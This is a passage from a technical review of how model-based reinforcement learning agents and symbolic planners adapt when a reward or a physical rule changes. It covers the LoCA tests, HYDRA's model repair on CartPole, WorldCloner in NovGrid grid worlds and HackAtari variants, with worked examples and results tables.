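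PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, and deleting single steps would break them. The modified agents therefore keep the sequence and erase only the outdated reward. The model can still learn from the images and movements, but it no longer trains on a reward of 4 at T1. With this change, both agents came close to the best return in Phase 2 of the Reacher task. DreamerV2 also succeeded in a harder version in which the two targets moved to new positions in every episode.

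LoFo depends on two conditions that these tasks met. Random movement must reach most of the relevant states, or the agent cannot learn a useful measure of distance, and the distances must stay the same. When a door closes, two places that were one move apart may become far apart, but a fixed distance network would still output a short distance between them. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward and say that if transitions changed, the agent would have to keep updating its distances. Their Reacher task also required little foresight, since a target was on average about 25 actions away.

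### Separate models for separate regions

Alver and colleagues divided the model as well as the data. During initial exploration, their agent groups states by the rewards they give. In all the runs they examined, it formed three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. The agent trains a separate *partial model* for each group, using only that group's examples, so the growing amount of data from the zone can no longer outweigh the few examples from T2.

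The agent also trains a classifier to recognise rewards unlike those it has seen before. When the agent receives a reward of 1 at T1, the classifier marks it as an anomaly. The agent then identifies the state's group, deletes that group's old examples and retrains only the affected partial model. Finally, it updates its value function with predictions from all three partial models.

Storing three complete models took about three times as much memory and running time as storing one. Another version took about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It uses a single network with a separate output for the reward in each group. After a change, it retrains one output and freezes the rest of the network. This is close to editing a single fact in a symbolic model, although the agent still needs examples to learn the new reward.

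With partial models, Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer all passed LoCA and adapted much faster than with LoFo. They did similarly well in two harder versions of the test. One added random noise to every reward, and the other also made the zone's floor slippery in Phase 2, with a slip probability of 0.2.

The slippery floor is weaker evidence than it may seem. The version that freezes the part of the network that predicts movement cannot learn how the floor has changed, yet it still succeeds, which suggests that slipping has little effect on the choice between T1 and T2. Grouping states by reward also suits LoCA unusually well, because the reward changes in exactly one group. If a door closed somewhere in the large region without rewards, no unusual reward would trigger the classifier.

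### What a pass leaves open

An agent that passes the test can correct one part of its model, retain the rest and change its behaviour in places it has not revisited. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analysing this one ability, not as a general benchmark. It does not test exploration, for example, because the experimenters place the agent right beside the change. In Sutton's mazes, by contrast, most of the difficulty lay in finding the new path.

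Meinert and colleagues add that LoCA divides experience into episodes and returns the agent to a chosen starting area after each one, whereas a robot in continuous use would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier actions. They also consider one local reward change too narrow a test to show that an agent can keep revising its model as other parts of the world change.

Meinert and colleagues infer from the failures that learning a model and searching it are not enough for an agent to revise only what has changed. The LoCA experiments did not include a symbolic planner, so they do not directly measure how much better one would do.

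### DreamerV3 and other kinds of change

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 are now old. DreamerV3 (2023) learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, training separately on each. Unlike LoCA, most tests of how DreamerV3 handles change alter the whole environment or switch to another task. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) retrains DreamerV3 after changes to a robot's dynamics, but leaves changes in reward to future work.

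In a related test, *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the reward everywhere at once by requiring simulated robots to run at a new target speed. A standard Dreamer agent struggled, but versions that also received an estimate of the current task as input adapted.

*Mars* (2024) tested a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, on altered versions of the game. Its average reward was 11.5 in the original game, 5.3 when only the terrain had changed and 1.2 when terrain, survival rules and task requirements had all changed. These scores show how badly the old policy fits the new worlds, but they are weaker evidence of whether DreamerV3 could use a corrected model, because its trained actor chooses actions directly, without comparing alternative plans during play.

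The replay buffer still causes problems for DreamerV3. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained it to control a simulated walking figure and then doubled gravity. An agent that kept its buffer of about 150,000 steps averaged 256 points per episode between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, while one that kept only the most recent 10,000 steps averaged 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent with the full buffer did better. It returned to roughly its old score of 900, while the one with the smaller buffer levelled off at about 716.

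In LoCA, clearing the buffer failed because nearly all the old data was still correct. When gravity doubles, nearly all the old data becomes wrong, so the agent loses little by discarding it. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the usefulness of old data depends on the size of a change and how it develops over time. An agent therefore needs to know roughly how far a change extends before it can decide what to forget. Yang detected the change in gravity by a sudden rise in the model's prediction error, and detection took between 200 and 1,000 frames. An agent can use this rise to decide when to discard data, but it cannot tell from a single total error which parts of the data are out of date. All of Yang's runs started from the same trained agent, so the exact scores may not generalise.

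DreamerV3 can also fail even when its world model has retained what it needs. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained it on a series of tasks and kept all its experience in the replay buffer. The world model could still distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in the earlier tasks, but the actor no longer performed those tasks. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill without any new real experience. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories failed in all three runs. Training the actor to imitate the imagined trajectories that the world model rated highly restored the skill in all three.

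## Balancing a pole after the physics changes

DreamerV3 stores the effect of gravity in its network weights, mixed with everything else it has learned. A symbolic model of physics represents gravity as one number, so editing that number changes the model's predictions for every state. HYDRA, a planning system from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, searches for such edits with no information about what has changed. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues tested HYDRA in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023) on CartPole, a standard control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.

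### Why a new plan is not enough

HYDRA's designers wrote its model in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can describe continuous motion. Besides actions, a PDDL+ model contains processes, such as the fall of the pole, which run by themselves whenever their conditions hold. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) gives the usual equations of motion for CartPole. The cart's acceleration is

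$$\ddot x=\frac{F+m_p\,l\,(\dot\theta^{2}\sin\theta-\ddot\theta\cos\theta)}{m_c+m_p}$$

where F is the push, m_c and m_p are the masses of the cart and the pole, l is half the pole's length and θ is its angle from the vertical.

If the cart becomes heavier but the model's value for its mass, m_c, stays the same, every new plan contains the same error. Replanning methods usually assume a sound model and attribute a failure to noisy sensors or a rare event, as Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) note in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, the fuller account of HYDRA. New sensor readings correct the agent's estimate of the current state, but not its prediction of what a push will do.

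Such errors matter a great deal in CartPole because an upright pole is unstable. With the usual masses and lengths, a small error in the predicted angle doubles about every 0.17 seconds. HYDRA plans at the start of an episode and then carries out the plan, which can cover 200 steps, or four seconds. That is enough time for about 23 doublings, so even a slightly wrong model can let the pole fall, which ends the episode.

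### The repair loop

After each episode, HYDRA simulates the actions it took, using its current model, and compares the predicted states with the ones it recorded. Mohan and colleagues define the inconsistency score as

$$C(\pi,D,\tau)=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i\gamma^{i}\,\bigl\lVert S(\tau)[i]-S(\pi,D)[i]\bigr\rVert$$

Here π is the plan, D is the model and τ is the recorded trajectory. S(τ)[i] is the i-th recorded state, S(π, D)[i] is the state the model predicts for that moment, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The discount factor γ gives later states less weight, because small measurement errors accumulate over time. The shorter 2023 paper uses the same sum without dividing by the length of the trajectory.

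A score above a threshold starts a search for a better model. The designers list the parameters that HYDRA may edit and a fixed step for each, such as 1 kg for the cart's mass. A repair is a sequence of these steps, up or down:

```
open = {the empty repair};  best_score = infinity
while best_score >= threshold:
    take the most promising repair from open
    for each allowed edit:
        extend the repair by that edit
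        simulate the executed plan in the edited model
        score the simulation against the recorded states
        remember the repair if its score is the best so far
        add it to open
return the best repair
```

HYDRA ranks candidate repairs by a weighted sum of the inconsistency score and the number of edits, so it prefers short repairs. The search is the same kind that finds a plan, but its steps change the model instead of the world. HYDRA compares all candidates with the same recorded episode, so the search uses computation but no further experience.

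### A repair worked by hand

Take a cart without a pole. The model contains a mass of 1 kg and a push of 10 N, which gives an acceleration of 10 m/s². The real cart now has a mass of 10 kg and accelerates at only 1 m/s². After 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds of pushing, the model predicts positions of 5, 20 and 45 cm, but the cart is at 0.5, 2 and 4.5 cm. With γ = 0.9, the score is

$$C=\frac{0.9\times0.045+0.81\times0.18+0.729\times0.405}{3}\approx0.161$$

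Let the threshold be 0.009, the value HYDRA used in a later CartPole test. Suppose the search ranks repairs by score alone and can change the mass by 1 kg or the push by 1 N. In each round it tries both edits on the best model so far. Edits in the opposite direction only make the score worse, so the table omits them:

| Round | Add 1 kg | Score | Weaken the push by 1 N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
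| 1 | 2 kg, 10 N | 0.0713 | 1 kg, 9 N | 0.1427 |
| 2 | 3 kg, 10 N | 0.0416 | 2 kg, 9 N | 0.0624 |
| 3 | 4 kg, 10 N | 0.0268 | 3 kg, 9 N | 0.0357 |
| 4 | 5 kg, 10 N | 0.0178 | 4 kg, 9 N | 0.0223 |
| 5 | 6 kg, 10 N | 0.0119 | 5 kg, 9 N | 0.0143 |
| 6 | 7 kg, 10 N | 0.0076 | 6 kg, 9 N | 0.0089 |

The search stops at 7 kg because the score has fallen below the threshold, although the true mass is 10 kg. Adding an observation at 0.4 seconds raises the 7 kg model's score to 0.011, and a second repair brings the mass to 8 kg. HYDRA sometimes approached the true value this way over several episodes.

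Without the pole, a mass of 1 kg and a push of 1 N would have fitted the record perfectly, since the cart's motion would depend only on the push divided by the mass. The pole makes it possible to distinguish a heavier cart from a weaker push because, in the equation above, only a heavier cart reacts less to the pole's swing.

### CartPole and an early deep Q-network

Piotrowski and colleagues tested two changes to the environment. Both lengthened the pole from 1.0 to 1.1. One also raised gravity from 9.8 to 12, and the other also reduced the cart's mass from 1.0 to 0.9. Each change came at episode 7, and the results are averages over five trials. The repairing planner returned to its best performance in around 20 episodes, or at most about 80 seconds of balancing, since each episode lasts no more than four seconds.

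*Model-Based Adaptation to Novelty in Open-World AI*, a workshop version of the study by Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues, gives more detail about the other agents. A planner that kept its old model lost about half its reward and never recovered, although it made a new plan in every episode. A DQN fell to about 25% of its earlier reward. It stayed there when its weights were fixed, and needed about 75 episodes to recover when it resumed training. Each trial lasted only 30 episodes, so the 75-episode figure must come from a longer run or an extrapolation.

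The DQN resumed training only when the experimenters told it that the environment had changed. HYDRA recovered in fewer than 20 episodes with or without this information.

The two repairs that Piotrowski and colleagues report do not match the real changes, which always involved two parameters. One repair only lengthens the pole by 0.3, and the other only raises gravity by 1.0. The gravity repair still makes sense for the first change because the rate at which a nearly upright pole falls depends mainly on gravity divided by length. That ratio was about 10.9 (12/1.1) in the changed environment and 10.8 (10.8/1.0) in the repaired model. HYDRA can therefore regain its performance even with an incorrect account of what changed, but the error could matter in a later task where gravity and length have separate effects.

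### Heavier carts, birds and a pogo stick

Mohan and colleagues extended the tests to three more environments. CartPole++ is a three-dimensional version of CartPole in which the agent can push the cart in four directions. Science Birds is a copy of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at pigs hidden in structures. PogoStick is a Minecraft task in which the agent gathers materials and trades with other characters to make a pogo stick.

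| Environment | Change | Immediate effect on HYDRA | HYDRA's recovery | Relearning DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | cart ten times heavier | falls to about 40% of best reward | near 100% in as few as 6 episodes | about 40% after 300 episodes |
| CartPole++ | push two or four times stronger | loses 80–90% of its reward | a few episodes | not tested |
| Science Birds | stronger gravity | large drop | about 20 episodes | not tested |
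| PogoStick | two, three or five times as many logs | score rises from about 10,000 to 15,000 | model corrected after one episode | not tested |

The CartPole++ comparison ran ten trials and used a DQN with more than half a million weights, much larger than the one in the first study. HYDRA's repair added 9 kg to the cart's mass and changed nothing else. The general search took 19 seconds on a laptop. A *focused* search, in which each candidate repair repeats a single kind of edit, took 1.34 seconds. It is faster because it assumes the change has only one cause, which was true here but not in the first CartPole study.

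One episode did not always provide enough evidence to identify the right repair. When the push became four times stronger, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair first and corrected it after later episodes. When gravity rose to 80 m/s², it kept searching for a repair but found none, because the pole had become impossible to control. When gravity only doubled, to 20 m/s², HYDRA's performance hardly fell and it attempted no repair. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, where the planner lost half its reward when gravity rose to 12 m/s² and the pole was slightly longer. The size of the initial drop evidently depends not only on the change itself but also on details of the planner and the task.

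Repair was slower and less regular in Science Birds, where the model was only approximate. HYDRA sometimes failed levels even before the change, so the designers chose a score based on the birds' maximum height and on which pigs survived, and set a high threshold for it. HYDRA also began repair only after the score had exceeded the threshold in more than three consecutive episodes. The time to a useful repair varied widely between the five trials.

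In a different Science Birds test, HYDRA reordered its tasks instead of repairing its model. Hitting the lower of two pigs made a platform collapse and block every shot at the upper one. HYDRA moved the failed first task to the end of its list, so it began to aim at the upper pig first. That worked in only about half of the games, because the shot was difficult and HYDRA had only two birds.

The change in PogoStick made a shorter plan possible, like the shortcut in Sutton's maze, but HYDRA did not have to explore to discover the change. It was already cutting trees, so it observed the extra logs at once.

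### What the planner knew in advance

HYDRA began with the correct equations for CartPole and a list of parameters that included every one the experimenters changed, so it only had to find new values for a few numbers. The DQN had no equations and had to adjust all its weights from rewards. The results show that a planner with this knowledge can recover quickly, but not how much of its advantage over the DQN comes from planning rather than from the knowledge.

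A learner could use the same knowledge. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) describes CartPole policies that receive gravity, both masses, the pole's length and the push force as inputs. Such a policy could train in HYDRA's simulator on many combinations of these values. After a change, HYDRA's repair search could supply the new values, and the policy would not have to relearn its weights. If the policy recovered as fast as HYDRA, the benefit would come from the editable equations rather than from searching for a new plan.

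Some learned policies also tolerate changes far larger than the 10% in the first study. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits how much information about each observation reaches the part of the network that chooses the action. With a well-chosen limit, a CartPole policy earned an average reward above 195 out of 200 for pole lengths from 1.7 to 6.8 and pushes of 80 and 160. Other methods learn to identify the change from data. *AdaRL* (2021) trained on carts with masses from 0.5 to 4.5 and tested on masses of 1.0 and 5.5, and *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varied the push and the pole's length. These methods would be more informative baselines than a DQN trained in a single environment.

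The planner's baseline was also weak. Replanning every few steps from the observed state would have corrected small errors before they doubled many times. A planner that did this with the old model might have coped with a 10% change without repair, though probably not with a cart ten times heavier.

HYDRA would have the most trouble with changes that its list of edits does not cover. Stern and colleagues consider a case where air resistance rises but HYDRA can edit only the strength of its push. The search would then weaken the push in the model. This works at low speeds, but the plans get worse as the cart moves faster, because air resistance grows with speed while the modeled push stays the same. HYDRA fails if no combination of edits comes close enough, or if it needs an action that its model does not contain.

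### Model repair in 2025 and 2026

Later systems depend less on a list of edits. In *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning*, Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues (2025) replace HYDRA's fixed steps with regression. When an action has an unexpected result, their system collects examples of it and fits a new formula for the affected variable. It tries a formula with that variable alone, one with all variables, and one that also includes their products and powers. It keeps the formula that fits best, or the simpler one if the fit is equal.

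The tests covered sailing, drone, expedition and Minecraft problems, with nine changes in each. The method learned 27 of the 36 changes exactly, typically within 11 problems, and often solved problems before it had found the exact formula. But every action had a single outcome, the agent could observe every variable, and only the numerical effects of actions changed. Apart from the repair methods, the only baseline was a planner with no repair.

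Noise and a large space of possible changes make the search harder. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) adapted HYDRA to simulated military missions with several aircraft. The team still chose the editable variables by hand, and when severe weather could be anywhere on the map, the number of combinations to check grew exponentially.

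*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) searches over changes to a model's program code, which can alter the form of a rule as well as its numbers. Without advance information about the kind of change, the system restored performance to its earlier level or better in some tests. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to add or remove single preconditions and effects in a faulty PDDL model. The language model infers what an action should do partly from its name, so it may err when the world has changed and the name has not. In one version, the language model also receives examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail.

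A more flexible search also finds more repairs that fit the same evidence. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tested this problem on 24 simulated devices, each with two stages that accept or reject settings according to hidden rules. In one case, 20 rules for the first stage and nine for the second fitted everything the controller had seen. Acting on a single repair from a language model cost 2.14% more than giving that repair half the probability and dividing the other half among all the rules that fitted. When the controller could also learn from its ordinary work on a series of tasks, giving all the rules equal probability cost less than favouring the language model's choice.

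The studies by Hwang and Won and by Aharoni and colleagues address HYDRA's dependence on a fixed list and on a single explanation. Neither included a reinforcement learning agent, so they do not address the weak learned baseline HYDRA was compared with. Balloch compared an agent that learns symbolic rules with DreamerV2 and PPO in grid worlds, and DreamerV2 adapted first after one of the changes.

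## Grid worlds in which a rule changes

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, an agent that starts with no rules and learns them from the results of its own actions. HYDRA, by contrast, started with equations that its designers had written. When an observation contradicts a rule, WorldCloner edits that rule in its symbolic model. It then retrains a neural policy, partly on steps simulated with the corrected rules, rather than searching for a plan.

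### Keys, doors and lava

The tests used NovGrid, which extends MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent can turn, walk, pick up keys and open doors. It first trains until its performance stops improving. Then one rule of the world changes without any signal to the agent.

NovGrid comes with 11 sample changes and groups them by their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* replaces it with one of about the same length. The WorldCloner experiments used one of each:

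- **Different key (delta):** a yellow key opens the door at first, but later only a blue one does.
- **Safe lava (shortcut):** lava along one side of a maze ends the episode at first, but later the agent can cross it to reach the goal sooner.
- **Harmful lava (barrier):** the agent can cross the lava at first, but later it ends the episode.

The lava and the keys look the same after the change, so the agent has to try them to find out.

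An agent that reaches the goal after t steps in a grid of height h and width w receives a reward of

$$1-\frac{t}{10\,h\,w}$$

On the 8-by-8 grids in these experiments, a score of 0.972 corresponds to about 18 steps and a score of 0.991 to about six.

NovGrid measures the initial drop, the score after one episode of further learning, the number of steps to recover, and the final level. The first measure, *resilience*, has two definitions. In the 2022 paper, it is how far the old policy still outperforms a random agent after the change, so higher is better. In the 2024 thesis, Balloch defines it as the loss from the agent's earlier best score, so lower is better.

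The 2022 paper illustrates the measures with PPO on a 6-by-6 grid. After 500,000 steps of training, the key changed. The old policy then scored only 0.05, compared with 0 for a random agent. One episode of further learning raised the score to 0.22, and it levelled off at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 more steps.

### Rules that WorldCloner can split

Each rule in WorldCloner's model has a condition on the state, an action and an effect, like an operator in PDDL. The condition gives a range for each numerical feature, such as the agent's column, and a set of allowed values for every other feature, such as the colour of a key. After every step during training, WorldCloner compares the result with its rules. If no rule predicts the result, WorldCloner creates a new rule, or widens or splits an existing one.

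Suppose an agent faces right in a corridor and repeatedly takes the action "forward":

| Observation | Response | Rules for "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| moves from column 1 to 2 | create a rule | column 1: move one column |
| in a later episode, moves from column 5 to 6 | widen the rule | columns 1–5: move one column |
| in column 3, does not move | split the rule and create another | columns 1–2 and 4–5: move one column; column 3: no movement |

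The second observation extends the rule to columns the agent has not tested. The third corrects this guess for one column and leaves the rest of the rule intact.

Under the rule for the door, the action "unlock" unlocks the door if it is locked and the agent is standing in front of it with the yellow key. After the key changes, the same action has no effect. Splitting the rule leaves no situation in which it still applies, so WorldCloner deletes it and records that unlocking with the yellow key does nothing.

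This correction needs only one observation, but WorldCloner must first detect the change. It stops learning once its policy and rules have converged, and resumes when the same rule fails twice in a row or when predictions from the same state keep failing on consecutive visits.

### Relearning the policy

WorldCloner trains its policy with PPO. After a change, 60% of the training steps come from the real environment and 40% from simulations with the corrected rules. In the simulations, the agent can repeatedly carry the yellow key to the door and fail to open it, so the policy learns to avoid this route without further failures in the real environment.

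The agent cannot learn to use the blue key in simulation, because WorldCloner does not yet have a rule that the blue key opens the door. The agent has to discover this in the real environment. As the value of standing at the door with the yellow key falls, the policy becomes more random, and eventually the agent arrives with the blue key. WorldCloner then adds the new rule, and the agent can practise the whole route in simulation.

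A planner would also have to discover the new key, but could find it more directly. If it assumed that an untested key might open the door, much as D* Lite assumes that unknown ground is free, it would fetch the blue key next. Once that key worked, it could search for a complete route, which takes very little computation on such a small grid. Balloch's experiments did not include a planner that searched WorldCloner's rules, so they don't show how many steps this would have saved.

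Retraining the policy probably accounts for most of WorldCloner's recovery time. In an empty grid, the rule learner started from scratch and made almost perfect predictions after about 2,000 steps. After the key changed, WorldCloner needed 980,000 steps to recover its performance.

### Three changes and three agents

Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO alone and with DreamerV2. All three agents performed almost equally well before each change. The table gives the average number of real steps each agent needed to recover, over three runs:

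| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different key | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava | 139,000 | not found in 2,500,000 | 83,000 |
| Harmful lava | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 recovered first when the key changed, in little more than half as many steps as WorldCloner. The two were nearly tied when the lava became harmful. When the lava became safe, WorldCloner was the fastest to use it, and DreamerV2 never discovered that it could. The results for the key change and the harmful lava are averages of runs that differed widely. In some runs, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found the new solution very early but did not settle on it. With only three runs, even the large gap after the key change might not be reliable.

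WorldCloner needed fewer real steps than PPO after every change, mostly because it replaced a share of them with simulated steps. If a simulated step were as useful as a real one, WorldCloner would need 60% as many real steps as PPO, which is 1,350,000 for the different key, 83,000 for the safe lava and 1,250,000 for the harmful lava. It needed that many for the safe lava and somewhat fewer for the other two changes. Balloch could not increase the saving by simulating a larger share of the steps, because the agent then did not fully recover.

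DreamerV2's training in simulation takes far more computation. It made 382 million policy updates after the key change, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner. Its learned model was evidently good enough for this training to help, so a quick recovery did not require a symbolic model.

WorldCloner also had an advantage unrelated to how it corrects rules, because its rule learner received the type, colour and position of each object, what the agent was carrying and whether the door was locked. Balloch notes that the method has no performance guarantees and has been applied only to worlds without chance events. A machine with complicated continuous motion would probably need a very large number of rules.

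### Why Dreamer missed the safe lava

DreamerV2's world model had learned that lava ends the episode. The policy trained only on simulations from this model, so the agent kept to the old route and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. Balloch and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between the policy and the model. Dyna-Q missed the new path in Sutton's 1990 maze for the same reason. In the LoCA tests, by contrast, Dreamer visited the changed place but did not properly use what it found there.

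PPO and WorldCloner escaped the loop because small random variations in their behaviour occasionally took them onto the lava, but both needed more than 25,000 steps to react. Although WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, it first had to make that observation.

The agents also had little incentive to search for a shorter route. Crossing the lava shortened the trip from about 18 steps to about six but raised the reward only from 0.972 to 0.991. DreamerV2 therefore lost only about 2% of the possible reward by taking a route three times as long.

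*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) tests whether better exploration helps PPO adapt, using methods that add random variation or reward unfamiliar experiences. In the version in Balloch's thesis, the best method depended on the change. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the policy network's weights, recovered from a key change in an average of 965,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO. But unlike NoisyNets, DIAYN, which encourages the agent to learn a variety of behaviours, reliably found the safe lava.

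NoisyNets took 965,000 steps, close to WorldCloner's 980,000, although NoisyNets has no model. The figures come from separate experiments, and the exploration study counted only runs in which the agent learned both the original and the changed task. The results still suggest that better exploration might save as much experience as WorldCloner's rules do.

Recovery time is an unreliable measure for shortcuts. NovGrid counts an agent as recovered when it reaches 95% of its final score. For the safe lava, a final score of 0.991 puts that threshold at 0.941, and an agent on the old route already scores 0.972. In the exploration study, plain PPO and five other methods have the same recovery time of about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, probably because they passed the threshold at the first measurement. Two of them, ICM and GIRL, did not consistently find the shortcut, so the reward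 curves are better evidence than the recovery times of which methods found it. The times for PPO and WorldCloner in the earlier table presumably depend on a stricter threshold, since both exceed the 25,000 steps that the agents needed just to react.

### Acting on the corrected rules

More recent systems plan with corrected rules, without retraining a policy. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model in another MiniGrid task. The agent had to choose among three keys to reach a box behind a locked door. The blue key opened the door for 20 episodes, and the green key opened it for the next 20. The red key matched the door's colour but never worked.

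EvoBelief stores rules of the form "if condition C holds, action A produces result Y" and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It accepts a new rule only after the rule has succeeded in separate tests across different episodes and, if the rule is meant to be general, with different objects. WorldCloner, by contrast, accepts a rule after a single observation. EvoBelief can also run experiments to test a rule. When it finds counterexamples, it first narrows the rule's scope, and it stops using the rule if no supporting evidence remains.

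Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with the same language model acting without learned rules. Each figure is the percentage of 60 episodes solved:

| Version of the task | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 62 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed action to open | 78 | 82 | 2 | 0 |
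| Easier control | 83 | 78 | 48 | 50 |

In the first version, EvoBelief probably did better after the switch because it had spent many early episodes on experiments. When the key changed, it only had to replace the rule about the key and could keep what it had learned about the box.

EvoBelief recovered within 20 episodes. WorldCloner's 980,000 steps amount to at least 1,500 episodes, since an episode lasts at most 640 steps. But the tasks differ, and a pretrained language model starts with information about what keys and doors are for. Wang and colleagues did not test a reinforcement learning agent, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from planning.

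A planner needs no new experience if someone supplies the changed rule. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise the agent, walls, lava, a button and a door in images. People wrote the rules for how these objects behave. In the changed world, the door alternately opened and closed after the agent pressed the button, and it crushed the agent if it closed while the agent was in the doorway. The researchers replaced the rules and kept the image network, and the planner solved 94.9% of the test problems without retraining.

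LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model, solved 7.2% of the problems. It received neither the new rules nor any training in the changed world, so it had little basis for predicting the door's new behaviour. Even in a simpler version with an ordinary door, on which it had trained, it solved only 37.8% of problems. The experiment shows how well a planner can use a correct edit, but it does not fairly test how quickly a neural model can learn the same change.

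A neural model can sometimes adapt without changing its weights. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained visual world models on a range of action rules, then gave them a record of recent transitions in a world whose rules were hidden. The models predicted and navigated better with this record, even though their weights were frozen. The tests included pairs of rules that the models had not seen together in training. This kind of adaptation needs little new experience, but the training must have prepared the model for similar changes.

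### A new goal and a limited search

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, changed the goal and left the rules of movement alone. Their system is a version of DreamerV3 that predicts rewards in two stages. A neural network first estimates a few symbolic properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A written function then calculates the reward from them. In a grid with its goal at (x_g, y_g), the predicted probability of a reward is

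$$P(\text{reward})=P(x=x_g)\,P(y=y_g)$$

A person moves the goal by changing the two coordinates in the function. The system can then choose its actions with Monte Carlo tree search, without new experience or retraining. As in Jensen's test with a moved goal, the system does not have to discover the change itself.

The tests used two sizes of a flat grid with four rooms, two versions of a three-dimensional building and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The search had 256 expansions for each decision. With a network that had received the correct symbolic properties throughout training, it succeeded in the following percentages of episodes:

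| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat grid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large flat grid | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Coarse movement in three dimensions | 78 | 100 | 67 |
| Fine movement in three dimensions | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Overall, the system succeeded in 75.6% of episodes. A version that received the correct properties only at selected places or box positions succeeded in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so errors in the learned model explain only a small part of the failures.

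Most failures came from the search, which was *uninformed*, meaning it had no heuristic. With three possible actions, there are 729 sequences of six moves, too many for 256 expansions to cover. In the building with fine movement, a right-angle turn alone takes six actions. Even successful searches could find solutions longer than necessary. In the hard Sokoban task, their solutions were on average 72.5 steps longer than the shortest one.

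The value function learned in training estimates the distance to the old goal, so it is a poor guide for the search after the change. Tamassia and colleagues therefore also trained a new policy and value function inside the world model, again without new experience. The version with full symbolic information adapted almost immediately in all five environments.

This second test is the only one that includes DreamerV3, which cannot use the tree search on a new goal until it has learned a new reward predictor. The researchers relabelled its stored experience with the new rewards and trained it on the relabelled data. It adapted only in the small flat grid, and only when its whole world model could change. But DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the large flat grid or in Sokoban, so its failures there are weak evidence about its ability to adapt.

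## Atari games with simplified rules

HackAtari is a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* to test whether agents that had mastered a game could still play it after it was simplified. Because the games' source code is not public, HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, it holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it stops all the cars.

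### Scores before and after a simplification

Six of the agents learned from the screen image: DQN, three extensions of DQN, PPO, and IMPALA, a method designed to train on many copies of a game at once. Four others received masks or descriptions of the objects on the screen. Most of the agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The researchers then tested the agents on about 30 variations of 17 games without further training.

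To compare games with different scoring systems, they used a normalised score,

$$\frac{A-R}{|H-R|}$$

where A is the agent's score, R is the score of random play and H is that of a professional game tester. Random play therefore scores 0 and the professional scores 1. Averaged over the middle half of the results, DQN lost 1.3 on this scale, PPO 1.2 and IMPALA 0.5. IMPALA still played better than the professional on average.

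Delfosse and colleagues also tested people to check that the changes made the games easier. Each of 128 participants practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

Three of the changes show how much the results varied. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21:

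| Player | Pong | Opponent freezes | Freeway | Cars stop | Boxing | Player turns red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, screen image | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 | 99 | −1 |
| IMPALA, screen image | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 | 94 | −3 |
| PPO, list of objects | 19 | −20 | 31 | 0 | 87 | 87 |
| SCoBots, relations between objects | 16 | 17 | 30 | 41 | 51 | 51 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 | −3 | −1 |

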